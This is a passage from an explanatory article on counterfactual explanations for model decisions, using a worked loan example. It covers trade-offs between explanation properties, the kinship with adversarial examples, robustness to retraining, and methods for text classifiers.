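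Weak Validity avoids the problem, because a job would be enough for her as long as she keeps her home. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods return explanations that satisfy Novelty and Weak Validity, and that their distance measures only decide which of these explanations to return. But the advice depends on everything else staying the same. That condition failed when the loan applicant took a job across town and borrowed money for a car.

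Closeness, sparsity, realism and diversity are not among the nine axioms, so the theorems don't show that these four goals conflict. Amgoud and Cooper treat such properties as ways to choose among the explanations that a family of explainers allows. They note, however, that requiring actionability may break Success.

### Which conflicts depend on the data

Closeness and diversity conflict for every model and every data set. By the triangle inequality, the average distance of two counterfactuals from the applicant is at least half the distance between them. If the lender wants two counterfactuals that are 2 MADs apart, it must accept an average distance of at least 1. Under L1, two counterfactuals that change no feature in common reach this limit exactly, as the income and debt counterfactuals do at distances of 1.35 and 0.675, so changing different features gives the most diversity for a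 given average distance.

Requiring counterfactuals to be realistic can't bring the closest one any closer, because it only removes candidates. Whether the closest remaining one is farther away depends on where the real cases lie. In Parmentier and Vidal's tests, requiring plausibility didn't increase the distance for the spam filter but greatly increased it for credit card default.

Whether closeness and sparsity conflict depends on the distance measure and the constraints. With the lender's formula, they conflict under L2, but under L1 they conflict only when a constraint, such as the income cap of 34, prevents the full raise.

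For this applicant, the two counterfactuals, an income of 36 and a debt of 9, are close, sparse and diverse. Whether they are also realistic depends on the lender's past applicants. If people with the same income often have debts that differ by 3 or more from the usual amount, both counterfactuals describe ordinary customers. If debt follows income almost exactly, neither does, and the lender has to give up some closeness or accept counterfactuals that no real applicant resembles.

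## How does a counterfactual explanation differ from an adversarial example?

A change that gets an applicant approved may work only because it exploits a flaw in the model. Security researchers look for such flaws by constructing *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. In the best-known cases, someone changes the pixels of a photograph too little for a person to notice, and an image classifier confidently gives it the wrong label. Finding these inputs is almost the same computational problem as finding counterfactual explanations.

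### The shared mathematics

Both look for the altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') \neq h(x),$$

where $h$ is the model's decision. Wachter and colleagues describe the output of DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, as "a counterfactual by a different name". If the model's score $f$ is linear with weights $w$, DeepFool needs a single step:

$$x' - x = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w.$$

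In MAD units, the weights in the loan formula are 0.5 for income, −0.4 for debt and −0.15 for applications, and their squares add up to 0.4325. The applicant's score is −0.30, so DeepFool multiplies each weight by 0.30/0.4325 = 0.69 to get the change in each feature. The result is the same as the counterfactual with the smallest L2 distance in the earlier table, including the income raise of 3.47.

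Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, work out when the two kinds of method give nearly the same answer. They take the penalty method of Wachter and colleagues with squared L2 distance and put the weight λ on the distance instead of on the penalty. For a linear score and a target of 0, the best change is

$$x' - x = \frac{-f(x)}{\lambda + \lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w.$$

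This change points in the same direction as DeepFool's but is slightly shorter. The applicant's raise is 2.8 at λ = 0.1 and 3.4 at λ = 0.01, and it approaches DeepFool's 3.47 as λ shrinks to 0. Pawelczyk and colleagues instead say the two changes match exactly at a specific λ, because their appendix drops a factor of 1/λ. For the loan formula, that λ would be −0.76, and a negative λ would reward distance.

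The result holds only if both methods use L2 distance, the score is roughly linear around the person, and her score is close to the target. The gap between the two answers is proportional to her shortfall, so it would be half as large for an applicant with a score of −0.15.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also compare C-CHVAE, which searches among the codes of an autoencoder, with an attack that searches the same way. If both use the same generative model and every feature can change, their objectives are identical. Their outputs can still differ because each method samples codes at random. The distance between the outputs is at most the sum of the two search radii multiplied by the largest factor by which the generative model can stretch the distance between two codes.

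They tested this on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data. The measured distances between counterfactuals and adversarial examples never exceeded the theoretical limits, but the paper shows these distances only as plots. It does give numbers for how similarly the methods rank the features by how much they change them. A correlation of 1 means the same order. These are the averages for a neural network on the COMPAS data:

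| Counterfactual method | Carlini and Wagner's attack | DeepFool | Attack on an autoencoder's codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues, L2 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

So a counterfactual method is more like an attack that searches the same way than like the attack that corresponds to another counterfactual method. But the test used L2 distance and let every feature change. With MAD-weighted L1, the loan applicant's counterfactual is a raise of 6 with no other changes, which is much less like DeepFool's answer.

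### Four proposed differences

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, reviews how researchers have tried to tell the two apart. Some distinguish them by purpose, since an explanation reveals a change and an attacker hides one. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that a debt of 9 would have been enough. She can pay off 3, or she can type 9 into the form without paying. The model receives the same input either way, so purpose can't classify the input itself. Freiesleben rejects this criterion because a definition should not depend on the user's intentions.

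His own main criterion is whether the new decision is wrong, which it must be for an adversarial example but need not be for a counterfactual. He imagines a digit classifier that never makes mistakes. Someone could still alter a 3 until the classifier returned 9, but the image would then really show a 9. This classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing.

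This criterion works well for digits, where people agree on the right answer, but less well for loans. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that when an institution uses a prediction to decide who gets credit, there is no independent truth to compare it with. Freiesleben gives the example of an applicant who obtains a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has. If she repays the loan, the approval was arguably correct, and his criterion would not count her false application as adversarial. It would also exclude an invisible change to an image that happens to correct a wrong label.

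Browne and Swift think the difference lies in what the features mean. Income and grades mean something to the person who receives the explanation, but the redness of one pixel doesn't, so the same calculation explains a loan decision but not an image label. This criterion doesn't identify attacks, however, because they can also change meaningful features. The number of pets a loan applicant has is meaningful, for example, and Freiesleben cites attacks on tabular data that alter features experts consider irrelevant to the decision. Browne and Swift could reply that a counterfactual about pets does explain the refusal, because it shows that the decision depended on something the lender should disregard. Their criterion is therefore a better test of whether a change explains a decision than of whether it deceives a model.

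A visible change does not necessarily explain the decision either. Browne and Swift cite experiments in which changing a single pixel was enough to make a network choose a different label for most images. People can see the changed pixel, but they learn nothing from it about why the label changed.

The one-pixel attack is also a problem for the distance criterion. Wachter and colleagues objected that research on attacks used unsuitable distance functions, which spread small changes over many variables instead of changing a few. But a one-pixel change is as sparse as possible and still adversarial. Freiesleben argues that a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different decision, while an adversarial example may be further away. Suppose two altered versions of a rejected application would both be approved, and the more distant one differs only in also changing the applicant's gender.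 If she is shown that version, she will wrongly conclude that her gender mattered. But requiring the closest input would also exclude most counterfactuals that methods move further away to make them more realistic. Freiesleben accepts that such inputs can still be relevant explanations.

### Why many features make small changes powerful

The loan formula has three features, so the smallest changes that flip its decision are still large enough to notice. Suppose a lender's model adds up 1,000 features, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 and given a weight of 0.01. An applicant has a score of −0.3. Moving every feature by 0.03 standard deviations in the right direction adds 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.3 to the score and flips the decision. Flipping it by changing only one feature would require a move of 30 standard deviations.

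The table keeps the weights and the score the same and varies the number of features.

| Number of features | Change in each, if all change | L2 distance if all change | Change needed in one feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 9.5 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 30 |

L1 doesn't help here, because the changes add up to 30 whether one feature moves or all of them do. A short explanation also has to include large changes, because if no feature may move by more than 2 standard deviations, the applicant needs to change at least 15 of them.

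If the 1,000 features are independent, scores have a standard deviation of about 0.32, so she is almost one standard deviation below the threshold and not a borderline case. Moving each feature by 0.03 in a random direction would not get her approved, because the changes would mostly cancel out and typically shift her score by only about 0.01. The change that gets her approved works because it moves every feature in the direction that raises the score.

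This calculation illustrates one explanation of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that many models behave almost linearly, so tiny changes add up. Researchers still dispute this explanation. Freiesleben reports that Tanay and Griffin showed linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples, and that Ilyas and colleagues found networks rely on patterns that predict the label well but that small changes can destroy. Freiesleben emphasises how little of a high-dimensional space the training data cover. Real images of different classes are far apart, so the nearest input with another label is probably unlike anything the network has seen. Tabular data usually have fewer features and simpler relationships between them, and sparse changes often keep those relationships intact.

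### Making image changes visible

Even a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit has 784 features, so a search for the nearest image with a different label tends to return one that looks the same as the original. Researchers have two main ways to get visible changes.

One is to change the classifier through *adversarial training*, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. The network then learns not to rely on patterns that tiny changes can erase. Suppose the lender's model used 10 features with a weight of 0.1 each instead of 1,000 with a weight of 0.01. Its scores would vary just as much, but reversing the applicant's decision would require changing every feature by 0.3 standard deviations instead of 0.03, or one feature alone by 3. Similarly, an image network that depends on fewer, stronger patterns requires changes that people are more likely to see. As with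 counterfactual training, the resulting explanations apply only to the retrained network.

The other way is to leave the classifier alone and restrict the changes. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) does this with a *diffusion model*, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The method runs an ordinary attack but passes the altered image through the diffusion model, which filters out fine-grained noise and unnatural patterns and leaves a change to the image's visible content. This works even for classifiers without adversarial training, but, as with other realism constraints, part of what the viewer sees comes from the diffusion model and not from the classifier.

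### How people correct a misclassified image

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) compared machine counterfactuals with ones that people drew. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy and selected 50 images it had misclassified. They gave 42 computer science students each image with its wrong and correct labels, and asked them to draw or erase pixels to help the network label it correctly. They also ran a pilot with 5 students and 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas. Four computational methods produced counterfactuals for the same images.

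The students made larger changes than the three methods that search close to the original image, even in the half of the digit group told to make the smallest changes possible. REVISE, which searches among an autoencoder's codes, made changes about as large as the students' or larger. The network had labelled one doodle of a helicopter a mushroom. Students added rotor blades to it, while the methods that found a counterfactual altered a few pixels almost imperceptibly.

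Delaney and colleagues then measured the network's average confidence in its predictions for the corrected images, over repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off:

| Who made the correction | Digits | Doodles |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Dhurandhar and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 0.16 |

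The students' images were usually typical of the correct class, while most of the machine counterfactuals barely crossed the boundary. Those counterfactuals are not adversarial by Freiesleben's criterion, because their new labels are correct. But the ones with invisible changes are no more informative than adversarial examples.

The students did not do best on every measure, since REVISE's digits were much more typical of real ones by the Local Outlier Factor. Delaney and colleagues also compared each machine counterfactual with the average of the students' drawings, not with any single student's. People who edit by eye can't see where a network's decision boundary lies, so the students could not have found the smallest change even if they had wanted to. The study shows which corrections people make, but it didn't test whether they would learn more from receiving these corrections than smaller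 ones.

### When advice works because the model is brittle

An applicant who receives a counterfactual can't tell whether it describes a good reason for approval or a flaw in the model. Suppose a lender's model gives applicants points for owning pets, and the lender truthfully tells her that it would have approved her if she had two more pets. The counterfactual is valid, close and sparse. It is also plausible, because plenty of approved applicants have pets, and actionable, because she can adopt two more. None of these properties shows whether owning pets makes anyone more likely to repay.

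The explanation is useful as advice only until the lender corrects the model, and following it would leave her no better able to afford the loan. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue such explanations are tricking their own models. But the explanation gives her excellent grounds for contesting the refusal, because it shows that the decision depended on something irrelevant.

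## Do similar people, and equally accurate models, get the same explanation?

A counterfactual that changes only sensible features can still be poor advice. Two people with nearly the same data may receive opposite advice, one person may receive different advice when the same program runs twice, and a retrained model may reject someone who made the changes the old model required.

### Similar people

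Suppose a lender offers small loans of up to 2 thousand and secured loans of 8 thousand or more, and refuses every request in between. For a refused request of $a$ thousand, the nearest approved amount is 2 thousand when $a$ is below 5 and 8 thousand when $a$ is above 5. Someone who asks for 4.9 thousand learns that she would have been approved if she had asked for 2.9 thousand less, and someone who asks for 5.1 thousand learns that he would have been approved if he had asked for 2.9 thousand more. The suggested change approaches −3 thousand as requests approach 5 thousand from below and +3 thousand as they approach it from above, so it jumps by 6 thousand between people whose requests are almost identical.

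The size of the change is 2.9 for both, so it doesn't jump. Anyone could first move to another person's position and then follow that person's advice, so if the same distance and constraints apply to both people, the sizes of their smallest changes never differ by more than the distance between them. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* describes the problem of two similar loan applicants, one of whom needs a minor raise while the other needs a major raise and other changes. An exact method can't produce that result, but a heuristic that overshoots for one of them can.

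The same paper, by Artelt and colleagues, gives an upper bound on the distance between two people's closest counterfactuals. If the people are $\varepsilon$ apart and one of them is at distance $D$ from their closest counterfactual, the two counterfactuals are at most $2\varepsilon + 2D$ apart. For the two loan requests, the bound is 0.4 + 5.8 = 6.2, and the actual gap between 2 and 8 is 6.

Artelt and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature of each case, then compared the counterfactuals for the original and the noisy copy. They did this for the closest counterfactuals and for plausible ones, which also had to reach a minimum density. The table gives the median L1 distance between the two counterfactuals for a softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes. The third column gives the average total size of the noise, 0.8 per feature.

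| Data set | Features | Noise alone | Closest | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 10.4 | 10.16 | 1.87 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 23.9 | 24.04 | 22.48 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 51.1 | 53.71 | 48.78 |

Plausible counterfactuals moved less than the closest ones in all nine combinations of data set and model, though often only slightly. But the closest counterfactuals moved about as far as the people did, which is not a sign of erratic advice. The large reduction on the wine data may mean that the density requirement sends many different cases to the same small region.

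The paper's theorem for linear classifiers needs the same caution. With noise of this kind and $d$ features, the expected squared L2 distance between the two counterfactuals is $d - 1$, which Artelt and colleagues call a "curse of dimensionality". But noise parallel to the decision boundary moves the person and her counterfactual together, so the change she has to make depends only on noise towards or away from the boundary. The expected squared difference between the two changes is therefore 1, whatever the number of features.

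### When no method can avoid a jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that explanations cannot always be both recourse sensitive and robust, so some jumps between the explanations given to similar people are unavoidable. An explanation is *recourse sensitive* if it points in a direction that would get the person a good enough decision, whenever one is within reach. It is *robust* if it changes continuously with the input.

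Suppose people can change their loan request by at most 4. Someone who asks for less than 4 can reach only the small loan, so the explanation has to be negative. Someone who asks for more than 6 can reach only the large loan, so it has to be positive. A continuous explanation must therefore be zero somewhere between 4 and 6, and a person at that point is told to change nothing even though they could reach either loan. Measuring distance differently would not avoid this, because the argument doesn't assume that the explanation gives the smallest change.

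The conflict disappears if people can change their request by at most 2.5. Nobody who asks for between 4.5 and 5.5 can then get a loan, so the explanation can pass through zero in that range without anyone missing useful advice.

The theorem covers any method that gives each person one explanation with one number per feature. This includes LIME and SHAP, which give each feature a weight, and counterfactuals, which can be written as the change in each feature. The theorem applies whether people can change every feature, change at most $k$ features, or move only in certain directions. It requires that the possible inputs stretch further than one person can move, and that whether a decision is good enough depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. Fokkema and colleagues prove the result for L2 distance and expect it to hold for many other distances.

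Under these conditions there is always some continuous model for which no method is both recourse sensitive and robust, but the theorem doesn't imply this for every model. If the approved region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two approved inputs contains only approved inputs, the closest counterfactual in L2 distance is always unique and moves continuously as the input changes. The lender's original formula has a convex approved region, but the rule about small and large loans doesn't, because the line from 2 to 8 crosses the refused amounts.

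Convex regions are rare in practice, and Fokkema and colleagues show that one squared feature can be enough to cause the conflict. Exact ties like the one at 5 are also rare, but everyone who asks for about 5 has a near neighbour who gets the opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues think a lender that has to choose should give up continuity rather than useful advice. They also suggest giving each person a set of options. Everyone who asks for between 4 and 6 would then hear about both loans. An option would still appear suddenly once it came within reach, but nobody's advice would reverse.

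### Repeated runs

A program can also give the same person two different answers, because many methods use random numbers. Growing Spheres draws random points, GeCo changes candidates at random, and gradient searches often begin at random inputs. Suppose a search for the applicant who asked for 4.9 starts at a random amount between 2 and 8 and moves to the approved edge nearer to that starting amount. Half of the runs end at 8, although 2 is closer to 4.9. If the program starts five times and keeps the result closest to 4.9, it returns 8 in one of 32 runs on average.

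Fixing the random seed makes the explanation repeatable but no less arbitrary, since another seed might have produced a different one. An exact method removes the problem except where several counterfactuals tie. A lender that uses a random method can at least store each explanation, so that an applicant who asks again gets the same one.

### Equally accurate models

Suppose the lender retrains its formula on newer data. The weight on income falls from 0.05 to 0.039, the formula gains a constant of 0.33, and the other weights stay the same. The applicant's score is now 1.17 + 0.33 − 1.20 − 0.60 = −0.30, the same as before. The table shows what happens to the three pieces of advice.

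| Advice under the old formula | Old score | New score | Smallest change now needed in that feature | Size in MADs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 36 | 0 | −0.066 | income 37.7 | 0.77 |
| Debt 9 | 0 | 0 | debt 9 | 0.75 |
| 2 applications | 0 | 0 | 2 applications | 2.00 |

The smallest change is now to pay off 3 of debt. If she earns 36, as the old formula required, the lender refuses her. If the lender had given her all three options, two of them would still work.

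This problem can arise without retraining. Developers often find several models that are about equally accurate but disagree on individual cases, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) measure the smallest change that satisfies two such models. For the applicant, that change is the debt repayment, at 0.75, compared with 0.60 under the old formula alone. The paper derives an upper limit on the size of this change that depends on how the two models treat the people they refuse, not directly on their overall error rates.

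They then tested whether counterfactuals for one model also worked for others, using two credit data sets, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit. The other models were up to 20 linear models and 10 random forests with error rates within about 5 percentage points of the original's, which is a loose definition of "equally accurate". They compared two methods that look for small changes, Growing Spheres and the integer program of Ustun and colleagues, with a search among an autoencoder's codes, which aims for realistic changes.

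The paper gives the results only as plots. On Give Me Some Credit, roughly half or more of the counterfactuals computed for a linear model also worked for a forest. On HELOC, few did, since the scale of the corresponding plot runs only from 4% to 14%. The realistic counterfactuals transferred better in every test except the HELOC test from forests to linear models, where they did slightly worse. However, they required larger changes.

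Pawelczyk and colleagues also state that, with a perfect generative model, a realistic counterfactual is at most twice as far away as the closest one. This can't hold in general, because when the applicant's debt had to follow her income exactly, the realistic counterfactual was 1.95 away, more than three times as far as the closest one at 0.60.

*Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) studies the same question for deep networks. It calls a counterfactual *consistent* if a second network gives it the same decision as the first, and uses the *invalidation rate* to measure how often this fails. It tests both closest and realistic counterfactuals. More recent figures come from Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026), in *AVCG*, who trained five new networks on the same data and checked the counterfactuals found by the search method of Wachter and colleagues:

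| Data set | Valid for the model it explained | Valid for newly trained networks, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 76% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 75% | 34% |
| Heart disease | 58% | 41% |

Many of these counterfactuals were already invalid for the original network, so the last column includes both counterfactuals that never worked and ones that stopped working for a new network. Even so, more than half of the breast cancer counterfactuals that had worked must have failed for a typical new network.

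### Why distance from the boundary is not enough

An obvious remedy is to choose a counterfactual some way past the decision boundary, but how much this helps depends on where the models differ. For example, one counterfactual has an income of 38 and a debt of 12, and another has an income of 64 and a debt of 25, both with 4 applications. Both score 0.10 under the lender's old formula, so they are equally far from its boundary. The retrained formula gives the first a score of 0.012 and the second a score of −0.274.

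The two formulas agree at an income of 30 and differ by a further 0.011 for every thousand above it, so the same margin is sufficient at 38 and far too small at 64. Networks can also differ more in some regions than in others. Where training data are sparse, they barely constrain the boundary, and retraining may move it a long way. A counterfactual in a large approved region with no real cases nearby can therefore be far from the original boundary and still be rejected after retraining. This is probably why realistic counterfactuals tend to transfer better.

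### Protecting against a range of models

A method can instead require the counterfactual to work for every model in a specified range. ROAR, which Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed in 2021, does this by adapting adversarial training. It looks for

$$\min_{x'}\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \text{loss}\bigl(f_{\theta+\delta}(x'),\, y'\bigr) + \lambda\, d(x, x'),$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and Δ for the shifts in them that the user wants to guard against. The program finds the shift that harms the current counterfactual most, improves the counterfactual against that shift, and repeats. It may miss the worst shift in a complex network, so it doesn't prove that the result is safe.

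Interval methods can prove that a counterfactual will remain valid if the model's weights change within a given range. They replace each weight with an interval, such as 0.049 to 0.051 for income, and calculate the lowest score the counterfactual could receive from any weights in those intervals. If that score is still an approval, every model in the range would approve the counterfactual. In a neural network, the program passes the intervals from layer to layer, which can make the calculated score lower than the true minimum. The method may therefore reject counterfactuals that are in fact valid across the whole range.

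If every weight in the original formula, including a constant that is now 0, can shift by up to δ, the applicant's lowest possible score is

$$\text{score} - \delta \times (\text{income} + \text{debt} + \text{applications} + 1).$$

| Allowed shift δ | Cheapest safe change | Distance (L1, MAD units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | income 36 | 0.60 |
| 0.001 | income 37.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.005 | income 41.9 | 1.19 |
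| 0.011 | debt 4.6 | 1.84 |

The guarantee covers only the shifts the user has specified. At an income of 37.1, her score under the retrained formula would still be −0.02, a refusal, because the income weight moved by 0.011 and the constant by 0.33. Intervals wide enough for the change in the income weight alone would triple the distance, partly because they allow for all the weights shifting against her at once.

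*RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) provides software for comparing such methods. Its example uses the ionosphere data, which are radar measurements with 34 features, and a small network with 8 hidden units. The weights could shift by up to 0.005, and a counterfactual counted as robust if it passed the interval test.

| Method | L2 distance | Robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual (MCE) | 2.95 | 0% | 3.4 s |
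| Nearest real case (KDTreeNNCE) | 5.76 | 51.6% | 0.2 s |
| MCER | 4.84 | 64.8% | 137.6 s |
| RNCE | 6.03 | 100% | 3.9 s |
| PROPLACE | 6.02 | 100% | 12.9 s |
| STCE | 7.30 | 100% | 39.7 s |

All the counterfactuals were valid for the original network. The closest ones all failed the robustness test, as expected for points on the boundary. Of the four methods designed for robustness, only MCER scored below 100%. Full robustness roughly doubled the distance, but the nearest real cases were already almost as far away as the counterfactuals from RNCE and PROPLACE, so a lender that wants realistic counterfactuals may get robustness with little extra distance.

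The comparison covers one data set and omits ROAR. It measures robustness with a test from the same research group as MCER, RNCE and PROPLACE, and doesn't check whether the counterfactuals remain valid after the model is actually retrained. *CEL* (Furman et al., 2026) calls RobustX valuable for analysing stability but narrow in scope.

Retraining a tree ensemble on very similar data can change its structure a lot, so weight intervals don't suit this kind of model. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) presents a measure of how likely a counterfactual is to remain valid after retraining. Its method, RobX, takes a counterfactual from any other method and refines it step by step using this measure.

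A margin also helps people who can't follow the advice exactly. An applicant who aims for an income of 36 and reaches 35.8 is refused even if the model never changes. *Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2023) addresses such small deviations with CROCO, a method that guarantees a minimum level of robustness and balances it against distance.

### Averaging over plausible models

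Guarding against the worst model can require larger changes to a person's data, so AVCG, the method of Duell and colleagues, seeks counterfactuals that work on average across plausible models. It trains a network that takes a person's data and the desired decision and returns an altered input in a single pass, in about a thousandth of a second. The training rewards counterfactuals for which many plausible models assign a high probability to the desired decision, and penalises distance from the original.

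AVCG generates the plausible models from one trained network by *dropout*, which switches off some of the network's units at random. One version uses all the resulting networks. The other uses only a *Rashomon set*, the networks whose error on held-out data is within a chosen margin of the best.

Averaging an applicant's scores under two formulas can hide a refusal by one of them. At an income of 36.74, the applicant scores 0.037 under the old formula and −0.037 under the retrained one, so her average is 0 even though the retrained formula refuses her. AVCG averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which penalises clear refusals more heavily but doesn't rule them out.

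Duell and colleagues calculate how reliable a counterfactual is when its average probability of the desired decision is 0.95 and the variance between models is 0.002. By Chebyshev's inequality, a new model has at least a $1 - 0.002/0.45^2 = 99\%$ chance of giving that decision a probability above 0.5, assuming the new model comes from the same group as those used in training.

The experiments support the assumption for tables but not for images. On four tabular data sets, newly trained networks accepted at least 99.6% of AVCG's counterfactuals, while the figures for three rival methods ranged from 53% to 99.7%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, every network in the strictest Rashomon set accepted the counterfactuals that AVCG produced with that set, but newly trained networks accepted only 32% of them. Networks made from one network by dropout are probably more alike than networks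 trained separately.

The tables also don't report how far AVCG's counterfactuals are from the original inputs. On the census data, the counterfactuals hardly changed when the input did, and their average distance to real high earners was almost the same for everyone (8.32, with a standard deviation of 0.05). The network may have learned to send nearly everyone to one safe profile. The advice would then be stable but would barely reflect the person's own circumstances.

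### Honouring the advice instead

All these methods require the applicant to do more to allow for changes that the lender decides to make to its model. The lender could instead tell her the smallest change she needs and promise to approve her if she makes it, even after retraining, an option that Wachter and colleagues describe. She would then need an income of 36, not the 41.9 that intervals of 0.005 require. The promise could cost the lender money only when people follow the advice and the new model refuses them.

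Such a promise would also settle a legal uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues think that a bank may be liable for inconsistent statements if it invalidates its own advice. In 2020, Pawelczyk and colleagues knew of no legal framework for such cases and warned that advice that turns out to require more of people than promised could damage trust in automated decisions.

The case against the promise is strongest when the lender has retrained its model because the old one was wrong. If new data show that income predicts repayment less well than the lender thought, an applicant who reaches 36 is a worse risk than the old formula suggested, and a loan she can't repay harms her too. A promise also has to specify what else in her application must stay the same, and it doesn't prevent two similar people from receiving opposite advice.

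The choice also depends on what the explanation is for. If she wants to contest the refusal, she needs to know what the model used in her case required, so the right answer is an income of 36, even if no other model would approve her at that income. A robust counterfactual would overstate how far she was from approval. If she wants to reapply, the lender could promise to approve her if she makes the smallest change within six months, and recommend a robust change to people who need longer.

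## How are counterfactuals made for text classifiers and large language models?

Most of the methods described so far alter the numbers and categories in a table. A search can raise an income slightly and check whether the score improves, but it can't move gradually from "dull" to "lively". The altered text also has to be grammatical, so a program can't choose each word separately. Finally, texts have no natural measure of distance. "The film is good" and "The film is not good" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning.

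### Measuring an edited text

Suppose a classifier labels the film review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as negative. The review and the two edits below come from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026).

| Edited review | Word changes | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising. | 7 | 0.36 |
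| The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience. | 3 | 0.73 |

The *edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. *Closeness* puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{closeness}(x, x') = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)},$$

where $|x|$ is the length of the text, here in words. Edit distance treats all words alike, so replacing "dull" with "boring" counts as much as replacing it with "gripping". Researchers therefore also compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a network computes to represent a text's meaning. But a counterfactual for sentiment has to change the meaning, so the highest similarity is not the best result.

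The *flip rate* is the share of edited texts that get a different label from the original. It doesn't measure how much the texts were changed, so a program that replaced every negative review with "I loved it" would flip nearly all of the labels.

*Fluency* is how natural the edited text sounds. Researchers often estimate it from how predictable the text is to a language model, or ask people to rate it. *Why Are You Wrong?* (2025), which edits descriptions of 3D objects, uses the language model GPT-4o-mini to judge grammar instead. "I loved it" is fluent, so this measure doesn't detect the lazy program either.

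Kalyvas and colleagues add a measure of whether the edits fall within the passages people marked as the reason for the label. If a classifier relied on a cue that no person would mark, an edit exposing that cue would score zero, even though it would be the most informative.

### Removing words

Martens and Provost, who introduced counterfactuals for web pages, remove words rather than write new text. Their search first tries removing each word by itself. If no single removal changes the label, it keeps the one that moved the score furthest, tries removing a second word as well, and so on. Once removing a set of words changes the label, the search skips larger sets that contain it.

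Suppose a classifier scores a review by adding up word weights of −2.0 for "dull", −1.5 for "wooden", −0.5 for "slow", 1.2 for "lovely" and 0 for every other word, and labels the review positive if the total is 0 or more. The review "A dull plot, wooden acting and a slow start, but lovely music" scores −2.8.

| Words removed | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| dull | −0.8 | negative |
| wooden | −1.3 | negative |
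| slow | −2.3 | negative |
| lovely | −4.0 | negative |
| dull, slow | −0.3 | negative |
| dull, wooden | 0.7 | positive |

The explanation is that the review would not have been classified as negative without "dull" and "wooden". For a linear classifier like this one, the search finds the smallest possible set of words. For other classifiers it may not, because two words with little effect separately can have a large effect together.

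The remaining text, "A plot, acting and a slow start, but lovely music", is not something a reviewer would write. This doesn't affect the classifier here, which ignores word order, but a modern network reads words in sequence and has rarely seen such text, so its label may partly reflect the broken grammar. Removing words also can't explain a label that depends on what is missing, such as a negative label for a review that contains no praise.

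### Replacing words and rewriting sentences

MiCE, which Ross, Marasović and Peters proposed in 2021, replaces words instead of removing them. It first trains a language model as an editor on labelled texts with some passages masked, so that the editor learns to fill gaps to suit a label. To explain a decision, MiCE uses the classifier's gradient to rank the words by influence, masks the most influential ones, and has the editor fill the gaps for the opposite label. It tries several fillings and searches for the smallest share of the text it can mask and still change the decision. For the review above, it might return "A gripping plot, natural acting and a slow start, but lovely music". Unlike the word-removal search, MiCE requires the classifier's gradient and an editor trained for the task.

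Polyjuice, which Wu, Ribeiro, Heer and Weld also introduced in 2021, is a general-purpose rewriter. They trained a language model on pairs of related sentences, each with a *control code* for the kind of change, such as negation, insertion or deletion. Given "The acting is wooden" and the code for negation, it might write "The acting is not wooden". Users can also mark where the change should go. Polyjuice doesn't use the classifier to generate rewrites, so to explain a decision, users have to generate many and keep those that change the label.

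Large language models can now write counterfactuals from a written instruction. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) compared Polyjuice with a mixture of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at writing altered versions of yes-or-no questions. On a diversity scale based on overlapping word sequences, the GPT models scored 73 and Polyjuice 44. The comparison favoured the GPT models because their instructions included the explanation that the new questions were meant to test, which Polyjuice did not receive.

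The wording of the instruction affects the trade-off between keeping the text close to the original and producing a successful counterfactual. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) uses a language model to edit answers, which a separate model then scores. Telling the language model to change only certain words produced the closest texts but the fewest successful counterfactuals, while setting no limit led to much larger changes. The final method asks the model to centre its changes on those words.

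### Explaining another model or oneself

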